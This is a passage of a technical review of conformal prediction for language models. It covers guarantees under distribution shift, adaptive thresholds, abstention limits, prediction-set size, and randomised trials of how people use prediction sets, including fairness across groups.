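The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, with a target miscoverage of 28% and δ set to the same value. Wang and colleagues calibrated on psychology questions and tested on 13 other subjects. Without the test, miscoverage exceeded the target in most subjects and reached 83% in mathematics. With the test, it fell to 15% in mathematics and was within the target in the other subjects. Calibrating on some other subjects still produced small violations, which SConU-Pro removed.

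The mathematics results improved because the system declined most of the questions. Before the test was applied, the answer sets contained the correct answer for only 17% of the questions. The test doesn't change the sets, so the kept questions whose sets contain the correct answer can be at most 17% of the original total. They made up 85% of the questions kept, so the system kept at most about 20% of the mathematics questions (0.17/0.85).

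Wang and colleagues also report violations within a single subject, which they attribute to outliers. For Qwen-2-7B on health questions with a 10% target, average miscoverage was 10.2% without the test and 9.4% with it. The figures come from random splits of one dataset, which are exchangeable by design, so the 0.2-point excess is more likely to be noise.

#### What the guarantee covers after rejection

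The test removes questions in use but leaves the calibration set unchanged, so the remaining questions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration questions, and the usual theorem doesn't cover them. If the original questions were exchangeable and the system declines a fraction d of them, the miscoverage rate among the rest is at most α/(1−d), which is 39% when α and d are both 0.28. The actual rate is usually lower because the system tends to decline questions whose answer sets omit the correct answer.

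One can obtain a proper guarantee by choosing an uncertainty cut-off on separate data, applying it to both the calibration questions and the new ones, and calibrating only on the questions that pass. This works if the questions that pass are exchangeable, but no test based on uncertainty can ensure that, because a model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar subject and such questions would pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two questions can have the same uncertainty when nearly all the answers to one are right and nearly all the answers to the other are wrong. They suggest testing several measures of uncertainty together, which would detect more unusual questions but not those on which every measure looks normal.

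### Updating the threshold from feedback

If the system learns the correct answer after each question, it can adjust the threshold as it goes. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this idea in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference, in a form that adjusts the target level. A version that adjusts the threshold directly is

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\gamma\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where eₜ is 1 if the set for question t omitted the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss raises the threshold by 0.009 and each success lowers it by 0.001, so the threshold stays level when one set in ten misses.

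Adding up the updates over T questions gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t=\alpha+\frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\gamma T}.$$

For multiple-choice questions with scores between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range. It falls when it is above 1, because the sets then contain every option and never miss, and it rises when it is below 0, because the sets are then empty and always miss. After T questions, the observed miss rate therefore differs from α by at most (1+γ)/(γT), which is about 1 percentage point for γ = 0.01 and 10,000 questions. This bound holds for any sequence of questions.

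The result covers only the long-run average miss rate. After 1,000 questions, the same formula allows the miss rate to differ from the target by 10 percentage points. A larger step size tightens this bound after fewer questions but makes the threshold fluctuate more. Misses can cluster in one group or one period. If the model fails to sample a correct answer on more than a fraction α of questions, the threshold keeps rising while the miss rate stays above the target.

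The need for feedback is a bigger obstacle in practice. An expert who picks the correct answer from a set confirms a success, but a user who receives only plausible wrong answers may never report the miss. If users report successes more often than misses, the system tightens the threshold when it should loosen it.

#### Kotte's test on new datasets

Kotte tested static and updated thresholds on systems that either give one answer or decline, so the test measured errors among the answers given, not miscoverage. In one task, the systems found names in text, with calibration on news articles and testing on social media or Wikipedia. In the other, they answered questions, with calibration on trivia and testing on Google search queries. The test covered 16 combinations of model and dataset change, all with a 10% error target.

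The static threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 cases, and so did the updated threshold at each of seven step sizes. In the remaining cases, the systems declined all or nearly all inputs. The models' average error on the new datasets was between 40% and 84% before they declined any inputs, so no threshold could have met the target without declining many of them.

This is weak evidence against updating the threshold in general, because the rule as printed moves it the wrong way. The system answers when its confidence score is at or above the threshold, and an error lowers the threshold, which makes the system more likely to answer the next question. The rule also counts a declined question as having no error, so even with its direction corrected, it would control errors as a share of all questions rather than of answered questions. If that share is 10% and the system answers half the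 questions, 20% of its answers are wrong.

Kotte also tried a sequential monitor, which keeps an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold and lets the system answer only if a bound is below the target. The error rate did not exceed the target in any of the 16 cases, but only because the monitor certified no threshold, so the system answered nothing. On an easier data-extraction task with a 10% target, Qwen2.5-14B answered 65% of the inputs and made no errors.

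The monitor also needs the correct answers to questions the system declined. Its bounds describe the average error so far, so they don't limit the error on the next answers if the questions suddenly change. If a long run of easy questions brings a bound below the target and every later question is hard, the system will give wrong answers until the bound rises above the target again.

Kotte proves that without feedback on declined questions, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee to keep its running error rate below the target, and concludes that this feedback is essential. In the proof, an adversary makes the first answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%. But the adversary could do this whatever feedback the system receives, so the proof shows that the guarantee is too strict, not that feedback on declined questions is essential.

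### Declining to certify

A procedure can output no claim about the new questions when the calibration data can't support one. Liu and colleagues tested such a procedure on questions whose answers appear in a given passage. They calibrated it on SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia articles, and applied the result to NewsQA, which uses news stories. They aimed to answer at least 60% of the questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong, so this test also concerns errors among returned answers.

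The procedure sorts the questions into predefined groups and estimates a weight for each group from labelled SQuAD questions and unlabelled NewsQA questions. It then tests the weighted error rate, with a margin for mistakes in the weights, and checks how many of the unlabelled questions the system would answer. If no threshold passes both tests, it certifies none. The guarantee assumes the weights are constant within each group.

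The procedure refused in all 1,000 runs with Llama-3-8B and all 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Labelled NewsQA questions that it had not used suggest that refusing was correct. With at most 10% of answers wrong, Llama could answer about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%, both far below 60%. A simpler baseline without a guarantee reported success in 99.9% of the Llama runs, although about 28% of its answers were wrong.

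A refusal to certify is weak evidence that the target is unachievable. In the synthetic tests, the same procedure failed to certify at least 575 settings that the version with exact weights could certify. If a user can label some of the new questions, recalibrating on them is usually better than estimating weights. For prediction sets with a 10% target, 100 labeled new questions are enough for a guarantee at 95% confidence if the sets at the chosen threshold omit the correct answer for at most four of them.

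## Set size, abstention and use by people

A prediction set can meet its coverage target and still be useless because it is too long or meets the target by including a statement that the answer may be missing. Someone also has to turn the set into a decision.

### When the set is too large to use

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, from December 2025, tested how well Gemma-2B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, could predict the first token of the answer to a reading-comprehension question. With a 90% coverage target and the APS score, the sets contained the correct token 91.2% of the time but held 847 tokens on average. The paper measures efficiency by the share of the vocabulary left out, which was 99.7%, but a set can score well on that measure and still be too large for a person to use.

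The threshold on the cumulative probability was 0.9847. After the first hundred tokens, each further token adds very little probability, so reaching the threshold can take hundreds more. The paper tests two remedies, separately and together.

| Method | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| APS on the full vocabulary | 91.2% | 847 |
| Restricted vocabulary | 90.8% | 142 |
| Sharpened probabilities | 76.4% | 3.1 |
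| Both | 89.7% | 4.3 |

The restricted vocabulary of 55,721 tokens excludes control tokens and every token whose probability never exceeded 0.00001 on 1,000 separate questions. If it contains the correct token with probability v, coverage is at least (1−α)v. The paper sets v to 1 because the restricted vocabulary contained every correct token on those same 1,000 questions. This is a weak check, because any correct token with a probability above 0.00001 was kept automatically. No correct token was missing on 3,000 Wikipedia passages either, which is better evidence and puts v for such text at 99.9% or more with 95% confidence.

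The reported probabilities don't explain why this change shrank the sets from 847 tokens to 142. On a typical question, about 3,200 tokens had a probability above 0.00001, so the dropped tokens should rank below those 3,200, and few of them should have been in the sets before the change.

Sharpening raises every probability to the tenth power and rescales the results, so a token half as likely as the top one becomes about a thousandth as likely. The long tail then adds almost nothing to the running total. However, the 76.4% coverage for sharpening alone is suspicious. A threshold recomputed from 3,000 calibration questions should give coverage within about two points of 90% for any fixed score, so the paper probably didn't recompute it correctly. With a correct threshold, sharpening alone might work as well as both changes together.

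A set of four tokens can represent fewer than four answers. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located", which are mostly different ways to begin the same answer.

### Sets that admit "none of these"

With the "everything else" label of Noorani and colleagues, a system can raise its coverage figure without finding any more correct answers.

Suppose the model draws no correct answer on 17.8% of questions, as in the earlier TriviaQA example, and the system returns everything it draws. The table compares four rules for adding the label.

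| When the system adds the label | Plain coverage | Coverage counting the label | Sets with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Only on failed questions, as often as a 90% target requires | 82.2% | 90% | 7.8% |
| On questions picked at random | 82.2% | 90% | 44% |
| Always | 82.2% | 100% | 100% |

The second and third rules have the same plain coverage and the same coverage counting the label, but the second gives far fewer warnings, all of them correct. The last rule has the best coverage figure, but its label carries no information. A report therefore needs all three numbers, and preferably the average set size.

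The Good–Turing rule in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* came close to the case in the last row. It added the label to every set in 24 of 29 combinations of model and benchmark, so it reached 98.9% coverage counting the label, compared with 65.2% plain coverage.

### Errors among accepted answers

Many users want one answer, which a set with several wrong candidates does not give them. *COIN* makes this objection to prediction sets and instead bounds the error rate among the single answers a system accepts. It computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on this rate for each uncertainty threshold and chooses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. If 20 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 14%, so that threshold would meet a 15% target.

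The error rate among accepted answers can be high even when few users receive a wrong answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets 2 of them wrong. The error rate is 20% among accepted answers but 2% among all queries. Their method bounds the rate among all queries, and miscoverage is also a share of all queries. A system can bring the rate they bound to zero by declining every query.

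On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an error rate of 16.5% when it answered every question. With a target error rate of 15%, COIN reduced the error rate to 14.2% and kept 85% of the correct answers, 36 percentage points more than an earlier method.

COIN's measure of correct answers kept is flawed because it counts a trial as zero if the measured error exceeds the target, which penalises methods whose error is close to the target. This penalty probably explains why the looser Hoeffding bound sometimes appears to keep more correct answers than Clopper–Pearson, even though a looser bound can only make the threshold stricter.

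The proof requires the bound to pass at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. But a threshold that accepts a single answer has a bound of at least 95%, so the rule, taken literally, would never accept anything. Fixed sequence testing would solve this if it started from a threshold that was chosen on separate data and accepts a reasonable number of answers.

### The smallest share of questions a system must decline

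The lower limit that Kotte proves on the share of declined questions applies to wrong answers as well as to sampling failures. Let μ be the error rate if the system answered everything, α the highest acceptable error rate among the answers it gives, and d the share of questions it declines. The model is wrong on at most a share α of the answered questions and at most all of the declined ones. Therefore

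$$\mu \le \alpha(1-d)+d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had an average error rate of 0.804 on NQ Open, a set of real search queries. At that rate, keeping the error rate on answered questions to α = 0.10 requires abstaining on at least 0.704/0.9, or 78.2%, of questions. For example, if a model gets 196 of 1,000 questions right, the system can answer those 196 and at most 21 that the model gets wrong without exceeding a 10% error rate, for a total of 217.

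A better model can lower the minimum, unlike a better threshold or more calibration data. A model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 0.70 on NQ Open, which reduces the minimum to about 67%. Kotte counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a more lenient rule would also lower the minimum.

Real systems usually have to decline more questions than the minimum. On NQ Open, none of Kotte's procedures could certify any threshold, even with a target of 20%. On CommonsenseQA, COIN's system needed to decline at least about 3% of questions to lower its error rate from 16.5% to 14.2%, but the figures above imply that it declined up to about 17%.

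A model can return a larger prediction set instead of declining to answer, provided the set contains the correct answer. Whether this is better depends on what the user can do with a list of candidates.

### People choosing from a set

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this in a randomised trial whose plan they registered in advance. The main experiment had 450 paid participants and three tasks:

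- naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds
- choosing the emotion that a Reddit comment expressed
- deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to

For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three options, and 50 saw conformal sets. The researchers calibrated both kinds of set to the same coverage and told participants what it was. Participants could choose any option, even one outside the set, and saw the correct answer after each response. The models were image and text classifiers, not chatbots.

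People were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of three options on all three tasks, with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008. On the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three options. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 options, and their length showed when the model was uncertain. The trial can't separate the effects of these two advantages. It found no consistent effect on speed.

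Two follow-up experiments brought the total to 600 people and 42,500 responses. In one, Cresswell and colleagues kept the model for the emotion task but used a worse score, which raised the average set size from 2.49 options to 2.77. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, but the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it is weak evidence by itself. A more informative pattern within the experiments is that people did best when the set had one option, and the worse score produced fewer such sets.

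The sets made people more accurate, but on two of the three tasks the model's top answer was still more accurate than people who had the sets. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time. For those two tasks, an organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the model's answers directly. On the photograph task, people were more accurate than the model even without the sets.

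The trial also didn't include people who saw a single answer with a confidence figure. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that nobody has clearly explained how sets compare with other ways of showing uncertainty, and that the best way to use a set is not well defined. A set doesn't show which of its options is more likely. With a cut-off of 22%, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25 give the same two-option set as probabilities of 0.45 and 0.45, although a person choosing between the options would treat the two cases differently.

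### Asking the model again with fewer options

A language model, like a person, can choose from the set. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) build a set for a multiple-choice question, delete the options outside it, and ask the model again with only the remaining options. If the set is empty, has one option or has all of them, they keep the model's first answer.

Deleting options removes distractions but sometimes removes the correct answer. Suppose the model's original accuracy is a, the sets have coverage 1 − α, and the model answers a fraction f of the shortened questions correctly when the right option is still there. The final accuracy is then about (1−α)f, so the method helps only if

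$$f > \frac{a}{1-\alpha}.$$

In one test, Llama-3-8B chose the right software tool from 15 options 81.4% of the time. The answer sets included the correct tool for 96.5% of questions and contained two options on average. For accuracy to improve when the model chose again from only the options in each set, it had to be right on more than 84.4% of the questions whose sets included the correct tool. It was right on about 91% of them, which raised overall accuracy to 87.9%.

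This was the largest gain among 27 combinations of model, dataset and number of options. Accuracy rose in 19 of them, significantly in nine, and fell slightly in the other eight. It improved little or not at all with only four options. Vishwakarma and colleagues also trained a score to produce smaller sets, and accuracy then rose in 24 of the 27 combinations.

The three models had at most 9 billion parameters. A stronger model has less to gain from pruning, because its accuracy afterwards can hardly exceed the coverage of the sets. If it is already right 97% of the time, sets with 95% coverage would probably lower its accuracy.

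### Equal coverage or equal set size

*With Malice Towards None* (2019) argues for equal coverage, meaning the same guarantee for every group, as a standard of fairness. A wider range of predictions for one group shows greater uncertainty about that group, which should prompt the user to collect more data. Equal coverage also keeps the stated error rate accurate for each group. If a doctor reads that the list contains the right diagnosis 90% of the time, that should also be true for older patients.

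Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, argue that sets should be judged by how much they help people decide correctly about members of each group. They ran a second registered trial with 600 participants and 30,000 responses. Participants identified occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. The trial grouped the people in the photographs by age and the people in the biographies and recordings by gender.

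Participants got either no help or one of three kinds of answer set, all with a 90% coverage target. The first kind used one pooled conformal threshold, and the second used a separate threshold for each group. The third kept every option above a probability cut-off chosen to give a certain average set size.

The researchers measured the benefit by the odds of a correct answer, which are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. With separate thresholds, sets raised these odds by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, though the drop was not statistically significant. The ratio between the two groups is 1.37/0.91, or 1.51. The table shows the largest such ratio for each kind of set, where 1 would mean that every group benefited equally.

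| Task | Kind of set | Largest coverage gap | Largest gap in average size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Pooled threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 options | 1.26 |
| | Separate thresholds | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Probability cut-off | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Pooled threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Separate thresholds | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Probability cut-off | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
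| Speech | Pooled threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Separate thresholds | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Probability cut-off | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, using a separate threshold for each group made coverage more equal across groups than a pooled threshold did, but made the benefits less equal. Cresswell and colleagues' explanation is that people do better with short sets, and equalising coverage lengthens the sets for hard groups and shortens them for easy ones. They therefore recommend equalising either the average set size or the share of one-option sets across groups.

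The evidence against equal coverage is consistent but limited. If separate thresholds made no difference, the ratio would still increase in all three tasks one time in eight, and the trial didn't test whether the increases were larger than chance would produce.

The evidence for equal set size is weaker. On the biographies, the probability cut-off gave men and women nearly identical average set sizes, but the benefits were as unequal as with separate thresholds. On the photographs, the probability cut-off produced a larger size gap than the pooled threshold but more equal benefits.

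Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, repeated the comparison with AI models as the decision makers, including GPT-4o-mini for the biographies. In all three tasks, the models also benefited less equally from separate thresholds than from a pooled one, but the effect sizes were very different from those for people. For the biographies, the ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.08 with the model and from 1.12 to 1.33 with people.

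They then added a task on predicting income and compared five calibration methods. In all four tasks, benefits tended to be less equal under methods with smaller coverage gaps and more equal under methods with smaller size gaps. Each trend comes from only five methods on one split of the data, so it can't show that set size is the cause.

One of the five methods sorts the possible answers, instead of the people, into clusters of similar difficulty and sets a threshold for each cluster. Liu and colleagues found that it best balanced helping overall with helping groups equally. Another method, which limits set size directly and lets the coverage level vary, helped groups most equally on photographs and biographies but helped less overall. Its biography sets averaged 2.5 options, compared with 1.7 for a pooled threshold.

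Equal set size is also a poor target by itself because always showing three options is enough to meet it. In the 2024 trial, that approach helped people less than conformal sets did. Sets of equal size can also still omit the correct answer more often for one group, which matters because participants in that trial chose from the set at least 92% of the time.

Equal coverage is the better standard when users rely on the stated error rate or when software acts on the set automatically. When people make the final choice, neither standard ensures that they decide equally well for every group, so the developer should measure people's accuracy for each group with and without the sets. If the sets for one group are too long to help, the remedy is a better model for that group. Until there is one, it may be better not to show those sets.
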